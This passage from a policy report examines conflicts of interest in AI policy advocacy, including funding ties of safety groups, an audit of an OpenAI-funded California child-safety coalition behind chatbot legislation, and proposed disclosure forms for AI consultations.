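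A panel trying to protect OpenAI would probably not have written this. The panel also wrote the brief before the conflicts became public, so it was probably not trying to repair its reputation, unless members already knew that a journalist was asking questions. A critic could reply that a brief about OpenAI's failure helps Anthropic, but the panel's main concern was how developers currently train agents, which is a problem for Anthropic too. A brief on a serious incident at Anthropic would better test whether the panel favors that company.

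The brief is therefore some evidence that the ties did not soften the panel's conclusions about OpenAI. The conflicts are still not acceptable, because governments can't check every future brief for bias.

The panel's own funders are public. Tech Policy Press lists the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a foundation set up by eBay's founder. However, the panel's preliminary report did not give the amounts, and Tech Policy Press objects that naming donors "is not the same as managing their influence". A list of the panel's funders also would not show when a member's research institute depends on money from an investor in Anthropic.

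Part of the problem comes from how governments created the AI panel. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that the founding resolution did not specify how the panel would get its rules of procedure. The UN's climate and biodiversity panels each had an assembly of member states to decide such rules, including those on conflicts of interest. The AI panel's members were publishing findings about companies before outsiders could see how anyone handled the members' interests.

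### Telling a finding from a smear

Accusations about funding can also help win policy arguments. In October 2025, White House adviser Sriram Krishnan complained of an "AI safety industrial complex" while the administration was publicly quarrelling with Anthropic. Fortune (2025) reports that he accused safety groups of trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through California. If officials see every safety group as part of a paid network, opponents of a rule can avoid answering the groups' arguments.

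Several such accusations appeared within eight days in September 2026, as pressure grew for a federal requirement to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. The timing suggests that some accusers wanted to stop that proposal, but it doesn't show that they were wrong. An official should examine the claims as carefully as if a friend of the groups had made them.

It helps to look first for an actual payment. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) attacks METR because its chief executive has supported open borders and because it collaborates with RAND, a research organisation that gets more than half its funding from the US government. A reader might dislike METR for these reasons, but they don't connect it to an AI company's money or show whether its evaluations are independent.

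Bass's claim that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll" is closer to a real finding, but it is exaggerated. METR denies taking Anthropic's money. Wise (2026), in *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, adds that METR and Anthropic share funders, that METR has had free use of AI models and that staff have moved between the organisations. These ties are legitimate to ask about. Free use of a model is in-kind support, though an evaluator has to use a model to test it. An accurate accusation, which an official could check, would be that METR takes no cash from Anthropic but has other ties to it, including funders who may gain from Anthropic's growth.

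Large totals also need checking. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes the New York Post's summary of the Bull Moose figures, which says the donor network has spent $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion, and calls the Post's use of them deceptive. The second figure matches Transformer's estimate of what the Anthropic co-founders' pledges were worth in early 2026. Those pledges are to charity, not specifically to AI policy. By the Post's account, $611 million went to political candidates, groups with undisclosed donors and AI safety organisations, which is about a tenth of the money already spent and 1.4% of the combined $43.7 billion. That is still a large sum, and the report would have been more persuasive if it had led with it.

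People who criticise hidden funding should hold their allies to the same standard. The Post quotes Nathan Leamer of Build American AI on the "huge ecosystem" behind warnings about AI. According to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, Build American AI receives money from Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes the AI safety side, and almost certainly has undisclosed donors too. The article also criticises Transformer's natural allies, because Leading the Future names all its donors and the safety side's committees do not. This criticism is more credible because Transformer depends on Coefficient and had little to gain by making it.

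A fair accusation against a funded group includes the group's reply. In November 2025, the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* examined journalists whose salaries the Tarbell Center pays. The article quoted the center's statement that funders have no control over what its fellows write, and mentioned that NBC had told its audience about the funding. Readers could consider both the funding and the denial, and an analyst could go further by comparing the fellows' stories with others from the same newsrooms.

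Finally, an official can ask what the accuser would accept as evidence of independence. Bass treats favourable reviews of Anthropic as bought and frightening warnings about AI as advertising for it. He even applies this theory to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could cause human extinction. If a group helps Anthropic whether it praises the company or warns against it, nothing the group says could count as evidence of its independence. A claim that METR reviews Anthropic more kindly than other companies would be much more useful, because someone could test it by comparing the reviews.

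## A worked audit of the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition

The Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition launched in California in March 2026 with 14 member organisations and a set of broad principles for protecting children who use AI chatbots. OpenAI provided all of the coalition's funding, and some members did not know this. An official who received the coalition's material would have had to separately judge the coalition, its member organisations, and Common Sense Media, a large child advocacy nonprofit that had made a deal with OpenAI over the same policy.

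### From a vetoed bill to a signed law

The dispute began with Assembly Bill 1064, which Common Sense Media sponsored in 2025. The bill would have barred companies from offering children any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging self-harm. Companion chatbots can keep up a relationship with a user over many conversations. Lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology companies opposed the bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), a staff analysis of a later bill, quotes Newsom's worry that the 2025 bill could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on children's use of these products.

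Common Sense Media and OpenAI then proposed rival California ballot measures. On 9 January 2026 they replaced both with a joint measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) announced that it had written the measure, and it welcomed OpenAI's "full support".

The San Francisco Standard reported on 1 April how the campaign for the measure had worked, and Zukas (2026) relays most of the findings in *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition Around Rules It Stands to Profit*. On 8 January, the day before the joint announcement, three OpenAI lawyers formed the coalition as a political action committee, which raises and spends money on campaigns. OpenAI pledged $10 million to promote the Act. In February, emails to child safety groups described the initiative as "sponsored by Common Sense". OpenAI's name appeared only in the legally required small print on an attached flyer, and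 by March that mention was gone too. By then, the coalition's public affairs firms were asking groups to endorse "core policy principles" instead of the ballot measure.

The coalition launched on 17 March, and neither its homepage nor its membership page mentioned OpenAI. Two of the 14 listed members resigned after learning of the company's involvement. A third member first heard of it when the Standard called. Wilkins reports in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding* that Josh Golin, who runs the child safety nonprofit Fairplay, declined to join after discovering OpenAI's role.

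In the week of the launch, the privacy group EPIC and other nonprofits wrote to OpenAI asking it to withdraw the ballot measure. EPIC (2026) objected that the protections were too narrow, that the measure limited families' ability to sue, and that a company facing such lawsuits should not write its own rules. OpenAI and Common Sense Media put the measure on hold and turned to the state Legislature.

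Legislators already had a bill of their own, Senate Bill 1119, which they later named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The Senate passed it 39 to 0 in May. LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) records the last amendments on 28 August, and the Legislature passed the bill on 31 August. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Newsom signed it on 10 September.

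Most of what is known about the coalition's emails and membership comes from the Standard. Zukas and Wilkins both repeat its reporting, so an official should count the three accounts as one source. Zukas also has a commercial reason to dislike the policy, as a writer for a company that sells VPNs, which people can use to get around some online age checks. Wilkins's headline presents OpenAI as funding the nonprofits' work, but the article describes requests for endorsements, not payments.

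"Secretly" is also a little too strong. OpenAI had publicly backed the Act since January, and the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence* reproduces a local television report that the company was "joining forces with" the coalition. A viewer would have learned of a connection but thought that OpenAI was joining somebody else's group.

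### Who depended on OpenAI's money

If OpenAI was its only funder, as the Standard reported, the coalition depended on company money for 100% of its income, and the concentration of that money was 1.00, the highest possible. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily* points out that outsiders did not know how much of the $10 million pledge had reached the coalition. Campaign finance filings should show the amount, but it would not change OpenAI's share.

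Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other technology companies, including some whose products it rates, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), an Associated Press story. The group is harder to assess because the story gives no amounts, so the share of the group's income that comes from companies is unclear.

Even complete accounts might understate what OpenAI's support was worth. Common Sense Media had written a ballot measure, and OpenAI pledged $10 million to promote it. If the coalition spent that money directly, none of it would appear as income in Common Sense Media's accounts, even though it paid for a campaign the group would otherwise have had to fund itself. OpenAI had also helped by dropping a rival measure. The official should therefore ask what Common Sense Media would have lost if OpenAI had pulled out in February,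 counting the campaign as well as any grant.

The member groups may not have depended on OpenAI at all, since the press accounts don't mention any payments to them. Some could still have received separate OpenAI grants, such as those for community nonprofits, so the official should ask them.

### The three proposals side by side

The 2025 bill changed considerably before the veto. The version that the Assembly passed in June 2025 required developers to audit "covered products", according to Digital Policy Alert's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act (AB 1064) was passed*. The California Legislature's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025), an analysis for senators, shows that amendments in September removed that category, which apparently removed the audit requirement too. CalMatters summarises the bill's liability terms. The best short guides to the law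 that passed are Office of Senator Padilla's *A Victory for Children* and GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

| | 2025 bill, as vetoed | January 2026 measure | Senate Bill 1119, as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Offer children no companion chatbot unless it is not foreseeably capable of listed harms | Build in safeguards against self-harm content, emotional dependence and simulated romance | Take reasonable measures to prevent listed harms |
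| Liability | Penalties sought by the attorney general; lawsuits by harmed children or their parents | Investigations and penalties by the attorney general; limits on families' ability to sue, according to EPIC | Action by public prosecutors; lawsuits by families over four kinds of violation |
| Age checks | No method named in the Legislature's digest | "Age assurance technology" to tell children from adults | An age signal that parents set on the child's device |
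| Audits | Apparently none after September 2025 | Independent and yearly, with risks reported to the attorney general | Independent, with confidential reports to the attorney general |

The liability row matters most to OpenAI. According to EPIC, at least seven families had sued the company by March 2026 over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations they linked to ChatGPT. EPIC opposed the January measure, but its summary of the measure is consistent with Common Sense Media's own list of provisions, which mentions enforcement only by the attorney general. The advocacy group Children Now also complained of "serious limitations on the ability to enforce the law" in its letter on the later bill. On liability, the January measure was clearly better for OpenAI than the bill Common Sense Media had sponsored a few months earlier.

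Senate Bill 1119 restored some of what families had lost by letting them sue over failures in crisis referrals, notices to parents, default protections and the prevention of harmful outputs. The version the Assembly committee analysed in July went further. It let a child who suffered actual harm sue over any violation, and it required a company to notify a linked parent within 12 hours of any substantial risk of serious harm. The final law requires notice only for a credible threat of imminent self-harm, or when the company knows that self-harm has occurred.

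The change in the main duty also helps companies. Under the 2025 bill, a company could have broken the law by offering a chatbot that was foreseeably capable of harm, no matter how hard it had tried to make the product safe. Under the 2026 law, a company that takes reasonable measures has a defence. But Newsom had asked for a bill that would not amount to a ban, so legislators had a reason to make this change regardless of what OpenAI wanted.

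OpenAI accepted audits in both 2026 proposals, which may be less of a concession than it looks, because a large company can afford an auditor more easily than a small rival can. American Innovators Network, an industry group, argued that Senate Bill 1119 would impose disproportionate costs on startups.

Zukas suspects another motive for the age checks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also chairs World, a company that sells biometric age verification and could gain customers from a legal duty to check ages. This suspicion was reasonable for the January measure, which called for age assurance technology in general terms. It fits the final law poorly, because a parent sets the child's age bracket on a phone or computer and the device passes it on, with no need for an eye scan.

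### A bought position or a bargain

Common Sense Media accepted weaker liability terms in January than in 2025, and OpenAI benefited. The group says it wanted a law. Its founder, Jim Steyer, told KQED that he would use whatever strategies got protections for children enacted, and said in the joint announcement that competing measures would confuse voters. The governor had just vetoed the group's preferred bill, and OpenAI had a rival measure and plenty of money to promote it, so a nonprofit with no OpenAI grant might have made the same deal.

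Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, was unusually frank about why the partnership appealed to the company. He told KQED that Common Sense Media has credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents, and described trust as important to "the societal license to be able to operate". In a letter to Newsom in August, OpenAI (2026) presented its support for Senate Bill 1119 as a continuation of earlier work, including its "leadership" on the January measure, which Common Sense Media had claimed to have written. Drafts from the negotiations would show which of them wrote the liability terms.

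The plan to put the measure into the state constitution counts against a simple compromise. Senator Steve Padilla, who later wrote Senate Bill 1119, objected that this would make the law much harder to revise. A group that accepts weak terms for now would normally want an easy way to strengthen them later. OpenAI had more reason to want terms that were hard to change. The stricter approach also had some chance elsewhere, since New York's legislature passed a bill that built on the language of the vetoed California bill.

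Common Sense Media's next actions fit the compromise explanation better. It gave up the ballot campaign, and by July it was supporting a Senate bill that let harmed children sue over any violation. A group that had sold its position on lawsuits would probably have opposed that clause or at least stayed quiet about the bill. Children Now and Encode, an AI policy nonprofit that OpenAI had subpoenaed in 2025, supported the bill but urged legislators to strengthen it, and the Children's Advocacy Institute would support it only with strengthening amendments. But the Los Angeles school district and the California Catholic Conference also backed the bill, so Common Sense Media's position was not unusual.

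The Assembly committee's staff wrote that Senate Bill 1119 was meant to build on the framework in the January measure. The deal may therefore have helped produce a stronger law than either side had agreed to. But legislators might have passed something similar without the deal, since only four members of the Assembly voted against the final bill.

OpenAI may have had some influence on the last changes. Its letter of support is dated 28 August, the same day as the final amendments. In it, OpenAI praised legislators for preserving "responsible uses of memory", meaning a chatbot's use of earlier conversations. The July text would have switched this memory off for children unless a parent agreed, and the final law still limits it by default. Other companies may also have asked for changes. Since April, a coalition of industry groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce (2026) had opposed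 the bill unless it was amended, and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks spoke of months of negotiation. An analyst could compare the texts of 17 and 28 August with each party's written requests.

### The verdict on the coalition

This audit grades each finding as established, likely, possible or unsupported. If the Standard's facts are right, it is established that the coalition launched as a front group rather than a captured one. OpenAI's lawyers created it, OpenAI paid for it, and the coalition's emails and website presented it as a community effort. Tom Lyon, a University of Michigan professor who studies corporate political influence, reviewed the website for the Standard and called it a textbook case of astroturfing, or disguising a company's campaign as a grassroots one.

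The coalition's principles may be good, but an official should read them as OpenAI's own comment rather than as the view of 14 child safety groups.

This verdict could change if governing documents showed that people outside OpenAI could overrule the company, or if filings showed other large funders from the start. Copies of outreach emails that plainly named OpenAI would also weaken it, because the Standard's account depends heavily on what those emails left out.

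The claim that the coalition affected the law is unsupported. In its emails, the coalition named some Assembly members' offices as collaborators, but those members told the Standard they had not discussed any bill with the coalition. Meeting records or messages between the coalition and legislators' staff could show otherwise.

### The verdict on Common Sense Media

Common Sense Media has a conflict of interest because it rates and campaigns on the products of a company that funds it. The money, or the promise of a $10 million campaign, may have influenced the liability terms it accepted in January, but capture is unlikely.

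The best evidence against capture is a report that Common Sense Media published on 7 October 2026, four weeks after Newsom signed the law. The group rated ChatGPT for Teens, OpenAI's version for users aged 13 to 17, an "unacceptable risk". It found that alerts to parents about suicide and self-harm did not work as intended, and urged OpenAI to restrict the chatbot to adults until it could offer a safe version. OpenAI replied that most of the testing might have finished before the parental controls were fully active, which would make the findings inaccurate.

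The report is evidence of Common Sense Media's independence even if OpenAI is right about the testing. In August, OpenAI had cited ChatGPT for Teens as proof that it was already putting the new law's ideas into practice. *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026) had also stressed that teenagers should keep their access to AI. A captured group would be unlikely to attack the product and ask for the loss of access that OpenAI most wanted to avoid, as Common Sense Media did.

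The report came after the law was settled, though, and a group can criticize a product harshly and still be lenient on liability. The most useful further evidence would be the dates and sizes of OpenAI's payments. If they began before 2025, Common Sense Media sponsored the vetoed bill against the wishes of a funder, which would make capture even less likely. If they began or grew around 9 January 2026, influence on the January terms would become likely. Emails that discussed a grant and the right to sue together would be even stronger evidence of influence. Minutes showing that the group had decided to drop the right to sue before it talked to OpenAI would be evidence against it.

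### The verdict on the groups that signed

The evidence does not show that OpenAI captured the member groups. The two that resigned acted as independent groups would, and their departure shows that the funder's identity mattered to them. A third group learned of OpenAI's role from a reporter, so it could not have considered that role when it signed. At least three of the 14 groups therefore signed without knowing who was paying. The other 11 may have known and not minded, or may not have known.

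In any case, their endorsements are weak evidence of the policy's quality. At the endorsement rates in the earlier example, 0.8 for a good proposal and 0.3 for a bad one, a campaigner would have to approach about 18 groups on average to collect 14 endorsements for a good proposal, and about 47 for a bad one. An official who saw only the list of 14 could not tell how many groups the campaigner had approached. Broad principles make the list even less informative, because almost any child safety group can agree with them.

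The official could learn more by writing to all 14 groups, naming OpenAI as the funder, attaching the bill and asking whether they still agreed. A group's confirmation would deserve more weight than its name on the website. It would deserve less if there were evidence of an undisclosed payment from OpenAI, or if the group had supported families' right to sue before joining and then dropped the subject.

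## Writing disclosure rules that officials can use

The public learned from a newspaper that OpenAI had paid for the California coalition, but officials can also ask groups about their funding. In the US, the FDA asked at its hearings on cancer drugs, and 20 of the 22 patient groups with industry funding disclosed it. The CDC did not ask when it consulted on its opioid guideline, and none of the nine patient groups with money from opioid makers disclosed it. Fabbri and colleagues, who compared the two figures, think the agencies' policies explain the gap.

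### What the two agencies asked

Under guidance from the FDA (2013), the chair of an advisory committee opens the public session by reading a statement that encourages speakers to begin by disclosing any relevant financial interest. For a hearing on a particular drug, the statement gives examples, such as travel that a company paid for or a grant to the speaker's organisation from the drug's maker or a competitor. Speakers with no such interest may say so, and those who prefer not to discuss money can still speak. Committee members may not question them further about it. The advocacy group Public Citizen wanted to allow such questions, but the agency refused, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA Policy On Financial Conflicts Of Public Speakers At Advisory Panels Unchanged*.

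The CDC's notice, *Proposed 2016 Guideline for Prescribing Opioids for Chronic Pain* (2015), told commenters to include the agency's name and the docket number. It did not mention funding, so a group could leave out its funding without breaking the instructions.

If disclosure had nothing to do with the agency, a gap this large would occur by chance about once in 370,000 times. But the two teams looked for funding differently. Lin's team searched websites, tax records and annual reports for the opioid groups' funders. At the FDA, Matthew Abola and Vinay Prasad relied mostly on what speakers declared. ecancer's *Uncovering the financial ties of advocates for cancer drug approval* reports that their online searches found only two undisclosed ties. If those searches found one in five hidden ties, there were ten in total, and the disclosure rate was 20 out of 30, or 67%, which is still far above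 zero.

The subject might also matter, because a group may be more embarrassed by money from an opioid maker than by money from a cancer drug company. In *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 17 meetings held between June 2018 and May 2025 by the FDA committees that review opioids. Of 137 presentations by members of the public, 109 (80%) included a statement about financial interests, usually that the speaker had none. People evidently answer the question on this subject too. But the figures come from transcripts, so they don't show how many answers were true.

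### What NICE's committees did not know

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) appraises treatments, and the health service in England and Wales must provide those it recommends. *Financial interests of patient organisations contributing to technology assessment* (Mandeville, Barker and colleagues, 2019) checked the declarations of 53 patient groups that had contributed to 41 NICE appraisals against other records. In the year they contributed or the year before, 38 of the groups (72%) had taken money from the treatment's maker or a competitor. The study found 144 such interests across all the groups' contributions, and NICE's committees knew about 30 of them.

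The committees did not know about these interests for two reasons. NICE asked about funding only when a group nominated someone to give evidence, so its rule did not cover 71 of them. Representatives should have declared the other 43 but didn't. If everyone had followed the rule, the committees would have known about 73 interests. If NICE had extended the rule to every contribution but compliance had stayed the same, they would have known about 59. NICE needed both a wider rule and better compliance, since either alone would have left about half the interests hidden.

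Representatives had declared only 41% of the interests the rule covered, which is good reason to suspect that a similar search at the FDA would find a rate well below 91%.

Fear of exclusion was probably not the main reason interests went undeclared. NICE invited 20 of the 21 representatives who declared an interest on the nomination form, and 23 of the 25 who declared none. Everyone who declared an interest at a meeting was allowed to stay. Some people may not have understood what to declare, because written and spoken declarations disagreed on 22 of 36 occasions. Patient groups asked for clearer guidance with examples.

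NICE changed its policy after the study and now requires nominated experts to declare their organisation's funding from the maker of the medicine under review. Its submission form also asks groups about money received in the past 12 months from that company or from makers of comparator treatments. NICE considered a longer period but decided against it, partly because an older interest would be unlikely to get someone excluded. That makes sense if the only decision is whether to exclude someone, but an official deciding how much weight to give a comment would want to know about a five-year grant that ended 13 months ago.

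### Givers, receivers and registers

In the NICE study, companies' records were a better source than the groups' own. The groups' accounts, reports and websites showed drug company money for 24 of the 53 groups, companies' individual disclosures showed it for 44, and all the sources together showed it for 46. But relying on companies works only if they report, and fewer than half of the 87 manufacturers had filed anything in Disclosure UK, the industry's voluntary database. The database also did not identify groups by their charity numbers.

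By 2019, France required manufacturers to report all payments to patient groups in a public central database, and its appraisal body regularly checked contributors' declarations against it. This system is stronger than either kind of report alone, because the appraisal body is likely to notice if a group leaves out a grant.

The US payments law is compulsory too. Congress widened it in 2018 to cover more kinds of health professional, such as nurse practitioners, but still left out patient groups. Fabbri and colleagues want such laws to include them. According to RAPS's *Researchers Find Most Expert Speakers at FDA ODAC*, the law also exempts drug companies with no product yet on the US market. A similar exemption for AI would leave out a company that had raised billions of dollars but not yet released a model.

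| System | Who reports | Compulsory? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA public hearings | The speaker, aloud | No | Speakers who prefer not to say |
| NICE | The group or its representative | Yes, for nominated experts | Money that stopped more than 12 months ago |
| Disclosure UK | Companies | Only under an industry code | Companies that don't file |
| French database | Companies | Yes | Gifts from private individuals |
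| US payments law | Companies | Yes | Patient groups |

Officials running an AI consultation should ask each civil society group about its company funding when it comments, while they can still use the answer. A compulsory register of company payments would be the best way to check those answers. Until one exists, officials can ask each company that comments to list its payments to civil society groups.

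### Whether disclosure helps the listener

Even a complete declaration may not help an official who doesn't know how far to discount a funded group's advice. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Volunteers guessed the value of the coins in a jar they had seen only briefly, and earned more for accurate guesses. An adviser who had examined the jar closely suggested a figure. Some advisers earned more if the volunteer's guess was high. These advisers suggested about $20 on average when the volunteers did not know about the incentive, and about $24 when they did. Volunteers who knew about the incentive discounted the advice, but not by enough, so they guessed slightly higher and earned less than those who did not know.

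Advisers may have exaggerated because they expected listeners to discount their advice. They may also have felt free to exaggerate because they had warned the listeners. For either reason, a group that has declared its grant might argue the company's case harder in a consultation.

Later experiments had more encouraging results for some forms of disclosure. Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found in 2013 that people trusted a conflicted adviser less but felt more pressure to follow the advice, because refusing would imply that the adviser was corrupt. The pressure fell when they could decide in private or when someone else made the disclosure. An official who reads comments alone is therefore better placed to resist this pressure than one facing a speaker at a hearing. Fabbri and colleagues cite another experiment, by Sah and Loewenstein, in which advisers who could avoid a conflict tended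 to do so if they would have to disclose it. Disclosure rules may therefore discourage some groups from accepting company money.

Unlike participants in the jar experiment, an official in a real consultation hears from opponents, can check a group's claims and may deal with the same group again next year. It seems safest to treat a declared grant as a reason to look for independent evidence, rather than to guess how much to discount the group's claims.

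Disclosure also doesn't help people who never get to speak to officials. At the FDA's cancer drug meetings, 95 of the 103 public speakers supported approval. Prasad suspects that patients who had suffered serious side effects were too sick to travel.

### The case for donor privacy

Some donors have good reasons to stay anonymous. In the 1950s, Alabama demanded the membership list of the NAACP, whose members risked losing their jobs or being attacked. The US Supreme Court ruled for the NAACP in 1958. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the court voted six to three to strike down a California rule requiring charities to give the state's attorney general the names of their major donors. California had promised to keep the names confidential, but had put nearly 2,000 of the lists online by mistake. AI groups have similar worries. OpenAI asked about its critics' funding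 in subpoenas to them, and a donor might hesitate to support a group if a powerful company could learn of the gift.

The 2021 ruling allows a state to require disclosure if the demand closely fits an important purpose. California had collected donor lists from tens of thousands of charities but seldom used them to start an investigation. A consultation form could be much narrower, applying only to organisations that choose to comment and asking only about funders with a stake in the proposal. It could also let a group describe an individual donor without naming them, for example as "an employee of an AI company".

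A narrow Supreme Court rule generally requires outside groups that file briefs in the Court's cases to say whether a party's lawyer wrote any of the brief and who else paid to prepare it.

A US agency that made the form compulsory might still face a lawsuit, so the FDA's voluntary approach is safer. But silence can then mean either "no funding" or "no answer", as it could for 28 of the 137 presentations in the GAO's figures. A box marked "we prefer not to answer" would show the official that information was missing and still let the group comment.

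### What AI consultations ask now

American AI consultations have followed the CDC's pattern more than the FDA's. In February 2025, the White House asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan and received more than 10,000 responses. It told respondents to leave out confidential business information but did not ask who funded them.

The EU has a Transparency Register for organisations that try to influence its policies. Under rules from 2021, a nonprofit that does not represent commercial interests must name any contributor that gives more than €10,000 and more than 10% of the nonprofit's budget. But a group can answer a European Commission consultation without registering. The 10% threshold can also be too high to reveal that one industry provides most of a group's money. Hiring Watch would not have to name any of the six software sellers that fund it, because each gives exactly 10% of the group's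 income, though together they provide 60%.

Britain's statutory lobbying register covers only consultants who lobby ministers and the most senior civil servants on behalf of clients, so a nonprofit's own staff do not appear in it. In government consultations, officials often ask representative groups whom they represent, but the answers do not reveal who funds the groups.

### A form for an AI consultation

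A disclosure form can fail because of small faults in its wording. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* found that 38% of FDA drug committee meetings from 2013 to 2022 included a patient or consumer representative who was active in an advocacy group that received drug company money. At 11% of meetings, the representative's group had received money from the company whose drug was under review. These representatives had to fill in a disclosure form, but the relevant section has the vague title "Other Involvements", takes up about 2% of the form and does not mention advocacy groups. *How are patient inputs considered in HTA?* (Gentilini and Rana, 2024) found that NICE had mistakenly asked about links to the tobacco industry instead of drug company funding in five of 15 submissions on treatments for very rare diseases.

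Officials should also take care in choosing how far back groups must report funding. When Mandeville and colleagues wrote, the Canadian and Scottish appraisal bodies used two years and the French one five. Ireland's also uses two years, according to NCPE's *Tip Sheet for Completing a Patient Organisation Submission of Evidence Template* (2018). Two full financial years and the current one seem a reasonable compromise for small groups with few staff. The form should also cover money a group hopes to receive, because a pending renewal may influence it more than a grant it has already spent.

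The threshold below for naming a donor is $5,000, or 1% of the group's annual income if that is less. Gifts from a parent company and its subsidiaries count as one, so a company cannot avoid being named by splitting a grant among them. Groups do not have to name donors of smaller gifts, but those gifts count towards the combined share. The question about outside help adapts one in the *Conflict of Interest Declaration* used by CDA-AMC, Canada's drug appraisal agency. It would have required the Florida NAACP to disclose that the electricity company had written its comments.

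Fair Shortlist might complete the form as follows when it comments in favour of compulsory audits:

| Question | Fair Shortlist's answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Whom do you speak for, and what was your income last year? | People who apply for jobs through AI screening software. $1 million. |
| 2. Which companies, company foundations or trade bodies with a stake in this proposal have given you money above the threshold in the last two financial years or this one? Give amounts, purposes and the year of the first gift. | A seller of screening software gave $150,000 last year and its foundation gave $250,000. The money pays four salaries and runs our telephone line. They gave the same the year before, which was the first year. Nothing yet this year. |
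| 3. Have they given you other help, such as staff, software credits, data access or event costs? Estimate its value. | The company lent us an engineer last year, worth about $50,000. |
| 4. Have you received money through another organisation, or from people whose wealth depends on such companies? Give the original source if you know it. You may describe an individual without naming them. | $80,000 last year through a donor-advised fund. We do not know the donor. |
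| 5. What share of last year's total resources came from all these sources, including gifts below the threshold? | 43%, or 50% if the unknown donor has a stake. |
| 6. Have you applied for more money from them, or have they promised any? | We have applied to renew both grants. They will decide in March. |
| 7. Did anyone outside your group ask you to comment, see a draft, or supply text, data or money for this comment? | The company asked us to oppose the audits. We refused. Nobody outside the group saw a draft. |

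A group with no such funding or help could answer the first question and tick "none" for the rest. Individuals commenting for themselves would not need the form.

The answers make Fair Shortlist's comment more convincing. The group depends heavily on a company that opposes the audits, will soon learn whether its grants continue, and still supports the audits. If the group had opposed the audits, the same answers would have given the official a reason to check its complaint records and ask unfunded groups for their views.

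Companies should answer a matching question on their own form about which civil society groups they funded, which of those they asked to comment, and what each one replied. The earlier example of ten groups shows why the refusals matter. A company may refuse to answer or leave out the groups that turned it down, but the groups' answers to question 7 would help reveal this.

The authority should publish both sets of answers in full beside the comments, because a summary can lose important information. NICE's minutes classed about 43% of clinical specialists' declarations as personal financial interests specific to the product under review, but *The Political Sociology of NICE* found that the true figure may be as high as 97%. Staff should then compare a random sample of groups' answers with the companies' lists, ask about any differences and publish corrections. Mandeville and colleagues criticised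 NICE's old policy because it set no consequences for people who failed to declare an interest. Even a small authority could impose a modest penalty by publishing a note about the failure beside the comment.

A coalition should also complete the form itself and send its answers to every member before it submits a joint comment. Under this rule, at least three of the 14 groups in the California coalition would have learned about OpenAI's money before officials saw their names.

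## Choosing safeguards beyond disclosure

Fair Shortlist could complete that form honestly and still have to wait until March to learn whether its funder would renew two grants. Disclosure makes officials aware of this pressure but doesn't reduce it. Other safeguards change who funds a group, how much any one funder can give, or which groups and experts an authority listens to.

A safeguard could count as successful if it made groups less dependent on companies, changed what they said, or led officials to better decisions. Dependence is the easiest to measure, because a group's accounts show it. The evidence on what groups say is indirect, because neither the opioid comparison nor the European one followed groups that changed their funding rules. Researchers have rarely measured the effect on decisions, and the best attempt concerns experts on drug panels, not civil society groups.

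### Refusing company money

Patients For Affordable Drugs Now campaigns for lower drug prices in the United States. According to its *Who We Are*, the group takes no donations from organisations that profit from developing or distributing prescription drugs. The rule covers middlemen as well as manufacturers, and the group criticises both. In its *P4ADNow Responds to FTC Settlement Addressing PBM Insulin Price-Gouging* (2026), it attacked the companies that manage drug benefits for insurers, then blamed insulin makers for repeatedly raising their list prices. It also opposes the EPIC Act, the bill whose 74 supporting signatories mostly had ties to drug companies.

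A group funded by drug companies would find these positions harder to take. But they don't show how refusing the money affects a group, because David Mitchell, who founded this one, held his views before it had a funding rule. He has an incurable blood cancer and started the group to campaign on prices without the industry's influence.

Refusing industry money also left the group dependent on another funder. Arnold Ventures' *Amplifying Patient Voices* says that Laura and John Arnold's philanthropy supported the group from its launch, and criticizes patient groups with industry money for often arguing against lower prices. The Arnolds don't sell drugs, but they have a view on drug prices, so the group might find it awkward to conclude that a price control had failed. The group's website answers a question about its funding with links to its tax forms for 2017 to 2023. Such forms usually don't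 name donors, so readers can easily learn that the group refuses industry money but have more trouble finding out who funds it.

The main objection to refusing company money is that it shrinks groups. Hennessy and colleagues call refusal the simplest solution but accept that groups would need money from elsewhere. The European Patients Forum, an umbrella body, got two-thirds of its 2022 funding from industry, so without that money it would have had to run on a third of its budget. If only the most scrupulous groups refuse, officials may also hear less from them and more from groups that take the money.

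An AI group needs a more detailed rule than a patient group does. It has to decide whether to refuse free software credits, gifts from AI companies' employees, and grants from foundations that hold AI shares. If it refuses all of them, it may have very few funders left.

### Limiting one company's share

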